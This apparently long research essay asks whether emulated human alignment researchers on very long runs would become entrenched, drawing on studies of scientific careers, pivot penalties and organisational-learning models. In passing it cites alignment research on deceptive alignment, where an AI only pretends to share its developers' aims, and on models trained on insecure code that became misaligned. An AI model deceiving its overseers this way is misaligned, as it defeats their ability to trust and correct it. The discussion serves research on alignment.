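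A change in library shelving gives rare evidence on working scientists. In the 1980s, many North American university libraries adopted new cataloguing rules, which moved the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for example, from A, for the association's name, to J. Researchers looking for it passed journals they would not otherwise have seen. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) compared citations before and after the change in about 2.4 million papers by 523,511 researchers at 115 universities.

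After their library reshelved its journals, researchers became one to five percentage points more likely to cite a journal that was new to them, from a base of about 69%. Those who had often cited work outside their main field used more unfamiliar and recent literature. Specialists, who had published a larger share of their papers in one field, relied more on familiar and older references.

Nahm and colleagues suspect this reflects inconvenience rather than entrenchment, since a specialist who could not find a journal in its old place could fall back on articles they had already collected. The specialists' papers were also no less innovative after the change than those of other researchers, at least by the disruption index. The comparison accounts for how much each researcher had published, so it is better evidence about specialisation than about long careers.

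### The cost of starting again

A scientist with an open mind may still decide that a new approach is not worth learning. Suppose that retraining takes two years, during which a scientist produces nothing, and raises output by 10% a year afterwards. If everyone retires at 67, the decision depends on age:

| Age now | Working years after retraining | Gain, in years of present output | Gain minus the two years lost |
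|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30 | 3 | +1 |
| 45 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 10 | 1 | −1 |

The 55-year-old loses by retraining even if they fully accept the new theory and learn as quickly as the 35-year-old, so we can't infer from their choice what they believe about the theory.

Skills that took years to build can also make researchers slower to change direction, whatever their age. Someone who is already excellent with the old method may produce only 5% more a year with the new one. Even over 30 years, that adds up to 1.5 years of output, less than the two years lost in switching. The burden of knowledge makes switching even less worthwhile, because the more there is to learn in a field, the longer it takes to enter.

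The calculation changes when the old method no longer produces anything worth publishing. Researchers then lose no output by retraining for two years, so even a 60-year-old should start again. People should therefore switch readily if they can tell that their skills have lost their value. The chess results suggest that they may notice late if the old method still works moderately well.

Retraining is also risky because work on an unfamiliar subject tends to do less well. Ryan Hill and colleagues called this the "pivot penalty" in a large study of papers and patents, published in *Nature* in 2025. They measured how far each scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the scientist had cited before. Papers close to their authors' earlier work were roughly three times as likely to become highly cited as those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly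 every field and had grown over several decades.

Scientists might change subject because their work is already going badly, which would make the move look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied changes that outside events prompted. When COVID-19 drew scientists into research on the virus, those who came from more distant subjects still did worse.

*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee's report on the study, praises the data but suggests other explanations. The rewards of a pivot may arrive too late to show in the citations that researchers count. Journals' preferences also change, and a scientist who stays on the same subject but starts citing new journals could appear to have pivoted. The referee adds that the study should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. Citations may miss some of these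 benefits, since scientists who keep entering new fields stay more disruptive late in their careers.

Lost expertise cannot fully explain the penalty for changing direction, because the penalty also affects people with hardly any expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral programmes penalise applicants who want to change discipline. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender who had published in the new discipline, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Part of the penalty therefore seems to come from how a field judges outsiders.

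The admissions committees may have been right to be wary of applicants who changed discipline. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations. These results don't show whether they lacked the training or received less help. Either way, young scientists who change direction also face a penalty, so the pivot penalty explains caution in general better than it explains a difference between old and young.

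### Reputation, rank and public commitment

An eminent scientist who changes direction can lose reputation as well as time. A geologist who has used a theory for thirty years can drop it with little embarrassment, but one who is famous for proposing it would give up the main reason people know their name.

During the rise of deep learning, successful machine-learning researchers tended to stay close to their old topics, and success predicted this better than age did. But success is also evidence that an approach works, so some of them may have had good reason to continue.

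High standing can also make it easier for scientists to change their minds. On Messeri's account of plate tectonics, established geologists could support a disreputable theory because their reputations could withstand the damage. Whether standing helps or hinders a change of mind may depend on where it comes from. It protects a scientist who takes up a risky new theory, but makes changing direction harder if it rests on the theory under threat. Ostwald accepted the existence of atoms in 1908, after years of arguing against them. His reputation as a chemist survived, and he won the Nobel Prize the following year for work that included his studies of catalysis.

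People of any rank can find a view harder to abandon once they have stated it. In a 1955 experiment, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had written down their own judgement beforehand were much less likely to give in to the group. Commitment helped them because their first judgement was usually right. A scientist who has defended a theory in fifty lectures has made a much stronger commitment, and will find the theory harder to give up whether or not it is right.

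Pressure to perform may have a similar effect. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) proposes that this pressure makes experts less flexible because they concentrate on showing their competence, and that humility and an interest in learning can counteract this. Trinh's sample was small. Bilalić and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts kept their theories and discounted the evidence when events proved their predictions wrong. Tetlock's experts had both long experience and public reputations, so we cannot tell which was responsible.

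Deference keeps useful criticism from reaching senior scientists. In a hypothetical laboratory, five junior members each have a 30% chance of spotting a flaw in the leader's theory. If those who spot it speak up half the time, the leader has a 56% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.85⁵). If they speak up only a tenth of the time, the chance drops to 14% (1 − 0.97⁵). The leader may then take silence for agreement and become more confident. Outsiders may also be reluctant to challenge a prominent leader.

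Administrative work could delay a researcher's change of direction without affecting their opinions. A method that takes 200 hours to learn would take 20 weeks for a junior researcher with ten free hours a week, but nearly two years for a head of department with two. An observer comparing their first papers using the method would see the head of department publish about a year and a half later, and might wrongly attribute the delay to reluctance to change.

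### What each cause depends on

In the table, "partly" means that the factor contributes to the cause or that the evidence is divided.

| Cause | Bodily age | Accumulated experience | Social position | Date of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline in fluid abilities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Greater reliance on general knowledge and gist | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Familiar solutions that hide better ones | No | Yes | No | Partly |
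| Stable schemas | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Skills that lose value when a field changes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Few years left to recover the cost of retraining | Yes, through retirement | No | Partly | No |
| Pivot penalty | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Reputation and public commitment | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Administration and deference from juniors | No | No | Yes | No |

The date of training matters because it determines which methods a scientist learned first, such as the statistics that cliometrics required.

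Researchers cannot separate some of these causes using ordinary career data. If everyone retires at 67, a scientist's remaining working years are 67 minus their age, so no analysis can distinguish the effect of having few years left from the effect of an ageing brain. Researchers would need to compare scientists of the same age with different retirement dates, for instance under different national rules. Even then, people who expect to stop work early may differ in health or ambition.

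The effects of experience and position are almost as hard to tell apart. Publishing many papers on a theory gives a scientist both practice with it and a reputation for it, so the persistence of successful machine-learning researchers could come from either. The finding that scientists cite older work as they age fits nearly every explanation in the table.

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but only on a small scale. The chess players had expertise but no reputation to defend, and Deutsch and Gerard's students made commitments without any expertise. Both experiments involved decisions made in minutes, and neither shows how strong the effect would be after thirty years.

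Studying scientists who start late can partly separate the effects of age from those of a long career. If they take up new theories faster than colleagues of the same age who started early, bodily ageing cannot explain the difference. But late starters will usually also have smaller reputations and fewer administrative duties, so the comparison would not show whether experience or position had slowed their colleagues down.

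## Whether emulated alignment researchers would become entrenched

Human researchers grow older as they gain experience, and both are possible causes of entrenchment. An emulated researcher could gain decades of experience without its simulated brain aging. Nobody has built such an emulation, so any forecast has to combine evidence about human researchers with the details of how the emulations would be run.

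### Proposals for long runs

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) is an early and unusually precise proposal for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out, instead of stating the goal itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach "indirect normativity". In Christiano's version, an emulated person in a hypothetical environment with powerful computers thinks for as long as it takes, and the AI adopts whatever values the person finally settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, only the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. His abstract does not mention entrenchment.

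A commenter on the forum post *An argument against indirect normativity* preferred a team of emulated researchers to a single person. They were not very worried about flaws in the plan, reasoning that the team could notice during the run any problem that people can notice today. That is a fair answer to simple oversights, but the commenter does not discuss entrenchment, which is hard for entrenched people to notice in themselves.

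Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describes a related design through a conversation between anime characters. A mathematical formula would pick out the humans who rate each of an AI's possible actions.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers emulating human researchers as an alternative to having AI systems do the research. An emulated person might have human-like values by default, whereas people would have to learn how to give such values to an AI. Emulation is also the only way he knows of to enhance human researchers without biological limits on their speed and number. He still thinks it unwise to count on emulation, partly because AI developers would probably have to hold back while others built the technology. In the main text, he discusses many ways alignment research could fail, but not entrenchment among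 emulated researchers.

Some people who discuss such plans have imagined emulations reasoning about their preferences for a million subjective years. Even much shorter runs would far exceed a human career. If emulations ran 1,000 times as fast as people, 30 subjective years would take 11 days and 300 would take less than four months, so a project that already had the technology would have little reason to stop at 30.

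### Hanson on subjective age

The 1,000-fold speedup comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* forecasts an economy of emulated workers, or "ems". Hanson considers how long an emulated mind would stay useful, though the book is not a plan for alignment research. He expects most ems to be near their peak productivity, which he places at a subjective age of 50 or more.

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he estimates that an em's useful career would last perhaps a subjective century, after which the em would have to retire to a slower speed. He also told The Jim Rutt Show, an interview podcast, that a typical em would live through about a century in the month that the em economy takes to double in size. (At 1,000 times human speed, a month is about 83 years, so the century is a round figure.)

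Hanson thinks ems would eventually become too inflexible to compete even without bodily decay, because he expects all software to lose flexibility as people modify it. The computer scientist Lemire (2015) restated this idea as "Hanson's law of computing", according to which any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. Engineers can change a program only so many times before they have to throw it away. A mind might have a similar problem if most of what it learned late in life depended on what it learned early, because giving up an early belief would then disturb everything built on it.

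The comparison with software is suggestive but weak. Programs often become hard to change because the original programmers leave and their successors don't understand the code, but a mind revising its own beliefs involves no such handover. Hanson's estimate of a century also refers to when ems stop being competitive, so an em might retire at 120 because copies of a 50-year-old do the job better, yet still be able to change its mind.

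### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting entrenchment has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Long careers entrench human researchers.
2. The main causes are experience and social position, not bodily decay.
3. A faithful emulation keeps those causes.
4. A long run lacks the newcomers and outside results that correct human fields.
5. So the emulated group would stay with its first paradigm.

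The premise about long careers is too strong, because age has only a modest effect on when scientists accept new theories, and the citation trends may have causes other than entrenchment. Someone defending the argument can instead claim only that experience narrows what people notice, as it did in the chess experiments. This is enough to justify concern about a very long run, but it doesn't show that a group would never leave its first paradigm.

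In the discussion under *Can you think of exceptions?*, readers of Hanson's blog disagreed about what causes inflexibility. One asked why the ageing brain's loss of fluid intelligence, together with ordinary incentives, couldn't explain it. Another replied that many experiments show that mental habits resist change, but nobody has clearly shown that fluid intelligence makes people more willing to change their opinions. This reader added that it might even make people more stubborn about views they are committed to.

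The chess experiments support the second reader's view, because the experts in them were young. But if bodily ageing matters more than it seems to, emulations would be less entrenched than human researchers with equally long careers.

A faithful emulation would also avoid some of the causes of entrenchment that come with a researcher's position. It would have no retirement date, and it could leave administration to a copy. In the earlier retraining example, learning a new approach was not worthwhile at 55, but a researcher with 200 working years ahead would gain 20 years of output for the two years lost. Emulated researchers would therefore have much stronger reasons to learn a new approach than any human has had.

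Those reasons help only if the researchers realise that the new approach might be better, which they may not notice while their familiar method still works. They would also still have reputations within the group. If twenty researchers spent a century developing one member's theory, that member's reputation would rest on it, and so would much of everyone else's work.

Engineers might instead alter the simulated brain to learn as a child's does. But Carlsmith's reason for trusting emulations is that they might have human values by default, and each change to the brain weakens that reason. The connections that hold a researcher's habits probably also hold their knowledge, so removing the habits without the knowledge could be difficult.

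Whether the premise about isolation holds depends on the people who design the run. They could admit new members or send in outside results, and a group studying AI could do its own experiments. Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers have unusually good experimental access to AI models, because they can study both a model's behaviour and its internal workings at the speed of a computer.

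Some designs need the isolation, however. Leake wants the formula to ignore all input so that the AI cannot influence the result. If the researchers could receive corrections from outside, a capable AI might be able to manipulate them through the same channel.

High speed would isolate a group even if its designers did not intend it. Suppose that training an AI model for an experiment takes a week of outside time. For researchers running at 1,000 times human speed, that week would last about 19 subjective years. They could run many experiments at once, but if each depended on the results of the one before, they could complete only one in a 30-year run and 15 in a 300-year run. Human researchers could complete more than 1,500 in 30 years. An emulated group could slow itself down while it waited, but it would lose much of the speed that made emulation attractive. Christiano's hypothetical environment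 avoids the delay by supplying the computing power, though only for questions that a computer can answer.

Emulated founders could also remain available indefinitely. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that emulation would let people preserve entire human minds and ask them about future choices. This would protect knowledge that human generations lose. But a group could also still be consulting its founder after 300 years, whereas in a human field other people move in when an eminent scientist dies.

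Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is too strong. Working geologists abandoned their first paradigm once there was strong evidence for plate tectonics, whereas forty years of newcomers had hardly changed opinion before then. So an emulated group would probably suffer more from a lack of outside results than from a lack of newcomers. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that an isolated group would be slow to abandon a mistaken first paradigm if it had no decisive way to test it.

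### Thirty years and three hundred

If emulated researchers began in their thirties, a run of 30 subjective years would leave them with careers no longer than those of many scientists in the citation studies. If their habits changed at the usual rate, they would cite only slightly older work by the end, and they would have avoided the bodily decline that human scientists go through over the same period. Hanson's 50-year-olds would reach a subjective age of 80, and there is much less evidence about scientists working at that age.

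The evidence from human scientists still covers only the length of such a run. Scientists with 30-year careers have had students, rival laboratories and a steady flow of other people's results. No field has worked for 30 years with none of these, so the effect of removing them is untested and could be larger than the effect of time.

For a run of 300 subjective years, even the length has no precedent. It is three times Hanson's estimate of a useful career and several times the longest careers in any of the studies. The obvious way to make a forecast is to extend a trend. If references age by one month for each year of a career, then:

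300 years × 1 month per year = 300 months = 25 years

The calculation assumes that the trend stays straight for about 260 years beyond the data. Suppose instead that references age by one month a year for the first 40 years, and that this rate then halves every 40 years. After 300 years, the total increase would be only about 6.6 years. Both rules predict the same thing for the first 40 years, so we can't tell from existing careers which is right. Scientists' tendency to repeat their topics does level off over their careers, which makes the straight line harder to justify.

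The figure of 25 years would also mean something different in a closed group, because the group would write its own literature. If a paper from year 300 cited work from year 275, that work would not have existed for most of the run, so the researchers citing it would hardly be clinging to what they learned at the start.

An entrenched group's references could have almost any average age. If half of its references in year 300 were to founding texts written just before the run, and the other half to papers ten years old, the average age would be about 155 years. But its members might instead take the founding texts for granted without citing them, and cite only each other's latest papers. The average could then be under ten years, and a reader who trusted the citation measure would think the group was up to date.

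Nobody knows how human memory would cope with 300 years of experience. An emulated researcher might forget their early training, which would weaken their attachment to the first paradigm they learned. They might also forget the reasons for a belief but keep the belief, which would make it hard for a later member of the group to find out what was wrong with it.

### Copies that agree

Copies of one researcher all had the same teachers and learned the same methods before the copying, so if that education misleads one of them about a question, it misleads the others too. A project that ran many copies of a good researcher and trusted what they agreed on would not catch errors of this kind.

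Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at first, and a researcher has an 80% chance of getting it right. If five researchers with independent errors give the same answer, the odds that it is right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If the five are copies, and their shared education is the only possible source of error, they will agree whether they are right or wrong. The odds are then 4 to 1, the same as for one researcher, however many copies there are.

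Real copies would fall somewhere between these cases, because each would make its own slips and have its own experiences after the copying. When *n* researchers estimate a quantity and the errors of any two have a correlation *r*, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from this number of independent researchers:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 10 researchers count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as |
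|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from ten copies to a thousand barely improves their combined judgment. Nobody has measured the correlation for copies of a person, and it would depend on the task. Copies checking a long proof for careless mistakes might make nearly independent errors, so their agreement would be useful evidence. Their errors would be much more alike when they judged whether the proof starts from sensible definitions, because they all learned those definitions from the same people.

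Hanson expects employers usually to copy whole teams together. Fifty copies of a five-person team would make 250 researchers with only five different educations. He also expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans. This selection could easily favour people whom one generation's leading researchers had trained and admired. Copies might develop different views if they spent decades on separate problems, but they have little reason to do so on a question where they get no feedback when they are wrong.

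### Where mistakes would be hard to notice

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it. In the kind that is easiest to check, they only have to see whether a number has improved, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they can test ideas with experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can do neither when they need to judge the work, so they can only think about it and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences.

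The classification does not depend on how much thought the work requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research under this definition because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Alignment research includes normal science and conceptual research. Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research include training language models on insecure code, which made them misaligned in other ways, and testing whether auditors could detect a model's hidden objectives. Conceptual alignment research includes defining what an agent is, working out how AI might become dangerous, and assembling the overall case that a system is safe.

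An entrenched researcher doing empirical work will eventually predict an experiment wrongly. The veteran in the earlier example, who began with odds of 99 to 1, fell below even odds after two strong results. In conceptual work the veteran may hear only arguments, each of which might favour the rival by only 1.1 to 1. The veteran would need 49 independent arguments of that strength to fall below even odds, and would also judge each argument's strength by standards learned in the first paradigm.

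Good intentions would not protect the group from entrenchment. Carlsmith notes that people who evaluate a human colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to do it well, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Evaluators might still have it for emulated researchers. But an entrenched researcher is honestly trying to do good research, so a check for sabotage or deception would not detect the entrenchment.

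Some conceptual questions later become empirical. Carlsmith gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers first discussed it in theory and could test parts of it once AI systems became more capable. A group that began a sealed run before those systems existed would have had to build them itself or keep debating the question without tests.

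The risk therefore depends heavily on the task. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems able to do expert-level alignment research without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. An emulated group working on that goal would get regular feedback, as long as it did not run too fast for its experiments to keep up. Carlsmith expects the full path to safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to require conceptual work as well. Christiano's emulated person would have to decide what an AI should ultimately value. No experiment can settle that question, and people propose the longest runs for questions of this kind.

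### Founder effects in alignment research

In genetics, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their descendants inherit whatever unusual traits the founders happened to have. Some people think something similar has happened in alignment research, with each generation keeping the assumptions it entered with.

Leake's dialogue expresses this opinion. The older characters came to the subject through abstract arguments about goal-pursuing AI systems and through the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets better at designing AI. They complain that newer researchers arrived after "being spooked by large language models" and therefore ask what it means for a language model to be aligned. A younger character replies that AI has turned out to look like language models and that recursive self-improvement is an obsolete idea. Each side thinks the other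 is mistaken because of where it started.

The dialogue is fiction written to explain one research plan, not a survey of what researchers believe, and Leake's sympathies are clearly with the older characters. The two generations started with different evidence, so some of their disagreement could be reasonable. One older character argues that the most dangerous kind of AI would kill everyone soon after somebody published how to build it. On this view, people would only observe the less dangerous kinds, so years of uneventful progress with language models are no evidence against the older theory. That may be right, but a researcher who reasons this way can keep the theory through any amount of uneventful progress.

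Carlsmith describes a similar division among people he has met. Some think conceptual alignment research is nearly the only kind that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. He does not attribute this to when they entered the field. His own views span Leake's generations, which suggests that a person's first paradigm does not determine everything they later believe. He takes very seriously the idea that AI could rapidly accelerate AI research, but he also puts much of his hope in experiments on models like today's.

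If there are founder effects, the date of recruitment would matter a great deal for an emulated group, because copying researchers would not supply training they lacked. A project that scanned alignment researchers in 2012 would mostly have found people who started from abstract arguments about rational agents, while one that did so in 2026 would find many who started with language models.

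## What turnover does for a research group and what could replace it

A human field brings in different training through new recruits, and the standard model of what they add comes from the study of organisations. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated a group trying to learn about a world none of its members can observe directly.

### March's model

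The world in the model is a list of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact: 1, −1 or, for no opinion, 0. The organisation also has a code, meaning its shared rules and received wisdom, which starts with no opinion on anything. For a research group, the code would be something like the standard textbook. Every period has three steps:

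1. Wherever the code has an opinion that a member does not share, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁.
2. The program finds the members whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. Where most of them disagree with the code, the code may change to their view.
3. Each member leaves with probability *p*₃, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes their place.

The probability of a change in the second step is 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ, where *p*₂ sets how readily the organisation revises its code and *k* is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If *p*₂ is 0.5 and eight of these members disagree while five agree, *k* is 3 and the code has an 87.5% chance of changing.

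If nobody ever leaves, the members and the code come to share the same beliefs, including some false ones, and learning stops. A member who is right where the code is wrong can correct it only before giving in to it. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the model to a single fact and calculated the odds. When one member is right and the code and everyone else are wrong:

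chance that the group ends up right = *q* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

Here *p* is the chance per period that a member adopts the code's belief, and *q* is the chance that the organisation corrects the code from a better-informed member. With *q* at 0.5, the group ends up right 91% of the time if *p* is 0.1, but only 53% of the time if *p* is 0.9. When *p* is high, dissenters take up the accepted view so quickly that they have little time to change it.

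Turnover can bring dissent back. March ran each version 80 times, with *p*₂ at 0.5, and measured the code's accuracy after 20 periods. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate when members adopted it quickly (*p*₁ = 0.9). When they adopted it slowly, turnover only reduced its accuracy, because the group already had enough variety and people left before they had learned much. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, so the gains came entirely from their diversity. March adds that recruits whose beliefs are already close to the code would help much less.

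Turnover matters more if the world changes. In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then became no better than guessing. With 10% of members leaving each period, it stayed moderately accurate.

### Later tests and critiques

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, ran an extended version of the model for 200 periods. In an unchanging world, groups learned most when only about 1% of members left each period. Compared with no turnover, the best turnover rate raised knowledge by an average of 8 points in an unchanging world and 42 in a changing one. The scale apparently runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for complete knowledge.

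In Jo's exact solution, a low turnover rate is also better when the world is stable. With one member at a time and *p* at 0.5, that member is eventually right 99% of the time if turnover is 1% per period, but 91% if it is 10%. With no turnover, the group can stay wrong forever. If the fact has a 1% chance per period of taking a new random value, and *q* is also 0.5, the best turnover rate rises to about 11%.

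The model's results for an unchanging world are probably the better guide to a fast emulated group, because the outside world would have little time to change even during a run of 300 subjective years. A small amount of turnover might then be enough, though the model's turnover rates can't be converted into years because its periods have no fixed length.

March's results also depend on what members know at the start. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, gave members more false beliefs than March had. When the starting beliefs were bad enough, groups did better if members adopted the code quickly, the reverse of March's finding. Preserving dissent helps only if some dissenters are right, so it can't help a group whose members have all learned the same mistake.

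There are some doubts about the original program too. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, cites a 2019 replication of March's model as a case where access to the original code helped locate problematic sections. But Rodan reproduced March's main results, and Jo's equations show the same general patterns, so the effect of turnover does not seem to come from a programming error.

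A more serious limitation is that March's program has the correct answers built in. It compares every member's beliefs with them, and the organisation learns only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its code. A research group has no such program to confirm that a newcomer's unpopular belief about AI alignment is correct. Newcomers provide variety, but the group still needs a way to tell which of their ideas are right.

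Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, provide evidence from real research teams. Managers at one American corporation's laboratory rated the performance of 50 project teams on a seven-point scale:

| Average time members had spent on the project | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
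| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Time on the project seemed to matter more than age. Among the 30 teams whose members averaged at least 2.5 years on the project, those with longer averages tended to have lower ratings (a correlation of −0.39, or −0.28 after allowing for age). Age had almost no association with the ratings once Katz and Allen allowed for time on the project (−0.08). The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline mainly to less communication within teams and with outside sources of information.

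With so few teams, the comparison between age and time on the project is only suggestive. Managers may also have moved good people off projects that were already going badly. Still, the result is worrying for a sealed group, which from the first day would have no contact with outside sources.

### Revolutions without newcomers

A field can also change direction because its old problems stop being worth the effort. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010), in *Research cycles*, built a model of this process, which they present as a rigorous foundation for Kuhn's theory. Researchers in the model want recognition and divide their time between existing fields and new ones. A paper in an existing field gives its author:

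value = *ω* − *β* ln(*n* / *n*₀) + *θ* ln(*n*′ / *n*)

Here *ω* is the field's potential, *n* is the number of papers in it, *n*₀ is the number every field starts with, and *n*′ is the number one period later. The *β* term lowers a paper's value as the number of papers in the field grows, and the *θ* term adds credit for later papers that cite it.

Researchers all stay in existing fields as long as another paper there is worth more than opening a new field. As those fields fill up, the value of a paper falls until some researchers open new fields. The best of these then attract people to exploit them. Research keeps alternating between opening fields and exploiting them if each hour spent opening fields leads to more than an hour of exploitation in the next period. Otherwise, it can settle into a steady mix of the two.

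In a numerical example from Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's 2007 draft, each hour spent opening new fields leads to about 2.3 hours of exploitation. Researchers do only exploitation for one or two periods, then also open new fields for the next one to six.

In the model, a new generation takes over in every period, but this does not cause the revolutions. The researchers have no attachment to the field they know, and they can all see how valuable a paper in each field is. An emulated group without newcomers might therefore go through revolutions too, provided its members noticed that their old problems no longer led to valuable papers. The chess experiments suggest they could be slow to notice, and the model does not include that kind of entrenchment.

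If the reward for citations is large enough, the model also allows for fashions, in which researchers open new fields because they expect others to build on their work, and that expectation is self-fulfilling. A closed group whose work was read only by its own members could go through such revolutions without getting any closer to the truth.

*Paradigm shift*, another model based on Kuhn's theory, gives newcomers a larger role. In it, researchers choose between two paradigms at the start of their careers, and an outside shock can change which one dominates. A group with nobody starting a career could not change direction this way.

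### Restarts and their cost

Nobody has tested a substitute for turnover on emulations, so the applications to them below are inferences from these models and from human groups.

A restart runs an emulation again from an earlier saved state. It removes the experience, habits and public commitments acquired since then, but it restores the same first paradigm, because the saved researcher had the same teachers. In March's model, each newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being right about any given fact, so ten newcomers have a 98% chance of including at least one who is right (1 − (2/3)¹⁰). But if all the founders of an emulated group learned the same false assumption, every restarted founder would still hold it.

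A project could save people before their specialist training and teach each run differently, which might change the first paradigm but would take time. Suppose it has 1,000 subjective years of one researcher's time and each run begins with 8 years of training:

working years = 1,000 − (number of runs × years of training)

Twenty runs of 50 years leave 840 working years, while fifty runs of 20 years leave 600. Since 840 ÷ 600 = 1.4, the shorter runs must produce 40% more per working year to break even. The answer depends heavily on the length of training:

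| Training per run | Working years, 20 runs of 50 | Working years, 50 runs of 20 | Extra output per working year needed from short runs | Yearly decline in output that would justify short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 960 | 900 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 4 years | 920 | 800 | 15% | 1% |
| 8 years | 840 | 600 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 12 years | 760 | 400 | 90% | 5% |

The last column assumes that a researcher's useful output falls by a constant percentage each working year and that a restart returns it to its original level. With 8 years of training, the shorter runs are better only if output falls by more than about 2.5% a year. At that rate, a researcher would end a 50-year run with about a third of their original output. The Quebec professors who were still publishing showed no such fall in the number of papers they produced, although counting papers would not reveal entrenchment.

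The calculation also gives every working year equal weight. If the aim is a single insight that breaks with an old theory, the number of runs may matter more. Fifty runs with a 2% chance each have about a 64% chance of producing at least one such insight, as do twenty runs with a 5% chance each. This assumes that the runs are independent, which they would not be if they all started with the same mistaken training.

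Saving researchers after their training would avoid repeating that training at each restart, but they would start with the same paradigm every time. They would also have to catch up on the previous run's results. They might adopt its conclusions as quickly as members adopt the code in March's model if they read them all, but they would repeat much of the work if they read none.

### New entrants and separate teams

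Staggered entry means adding people to a group at different times, so that it keeps getting newcomers and its members didn't all train at the same time. But existing members would keep their habits and standing, so newcomers might defer to them. The teams Katz and Allen studied did best when members' time on the project varied moderately, with a standard deviation of about three years, which suggests replacing people gradually.

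A project would have difficulty finding enough people who were trained differently, because a fast run would end before outside universities could train anyone. It could store scans of people from many schools of thought and admit them one by one. If it ran out of scans and the group taught its own recruits, they would probably learn the group's paradigm, and March expected recruits of that kind to help least.

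A group of 20 that replaced 3% of its members each year would need 600 new members over 1,000 years. If each needed 8 years of training, training would take up 4,800 of the group's 20,000 person-years, or 24%.

Another option is to divide the researchers into teams and keep each team from learning the others' conclusions. This addresses deference and early agreement, as limited communication does in Zollman's models. It does nothing about the habits that form within a team, and teams made up of copies of the same people would still share the paradigm they first learned.

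Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, simulated such teams by changing March's model so that members learned from each other instead of from a code. The organisation did best when about 10% of links ran between groups and the rest ran within them. The average score was 36.7 out of 100 when everyone was connected and close to zero when the groups were isolated. The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, reports that moderate linking remained best at different rates of turnover.

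The result for isolated groups may be too pessimistic for an emulation project. Each group had only seven members, who scored points only when they got several related beliefs right at once, and the groups never compared their answers. A project could keep its teams apart for 20 years and then have them exchange results. March similarly argues that several independent, competing projects may do worse on average than one coordinated effort, but that their results vary more, which can improve the chance that one of them is outstanding.

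### New topics and outside judges

Forcing researchers to change topic addresses the habits they form by solving one kind of problem for decades. Scientists who keep entering new fields stay disruptive for longer, although this may be because more curious people move more. Katz and Allen found no sign that long service with the company harmed performance once they controlled for time on the project, so moving experienced people between projects might be enough, without replacing them.

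Researchers who changed topics would keep their first paradigm if the new topic rested on the same assumptions. Rodan's simulations suggest that leaving the choice to them may not help much. In some versions, members experimented with new beliefs only where they, or the code, had no opinion. This did little for learning because it left confident mistakes untouched. Groups learned far more when members also experimented at random with beliefs that seemed settled. Forced changes of topic would therefore probably be most useful if they required people to check the group's basic assumptions.

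Frequent moves between subjects leave researchers less time to learn each one and then use what they have learned. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) concludes that exploring new work and exploiting existing work are both important to careers. A researcher who had to move every two years might never get past the learning stage.

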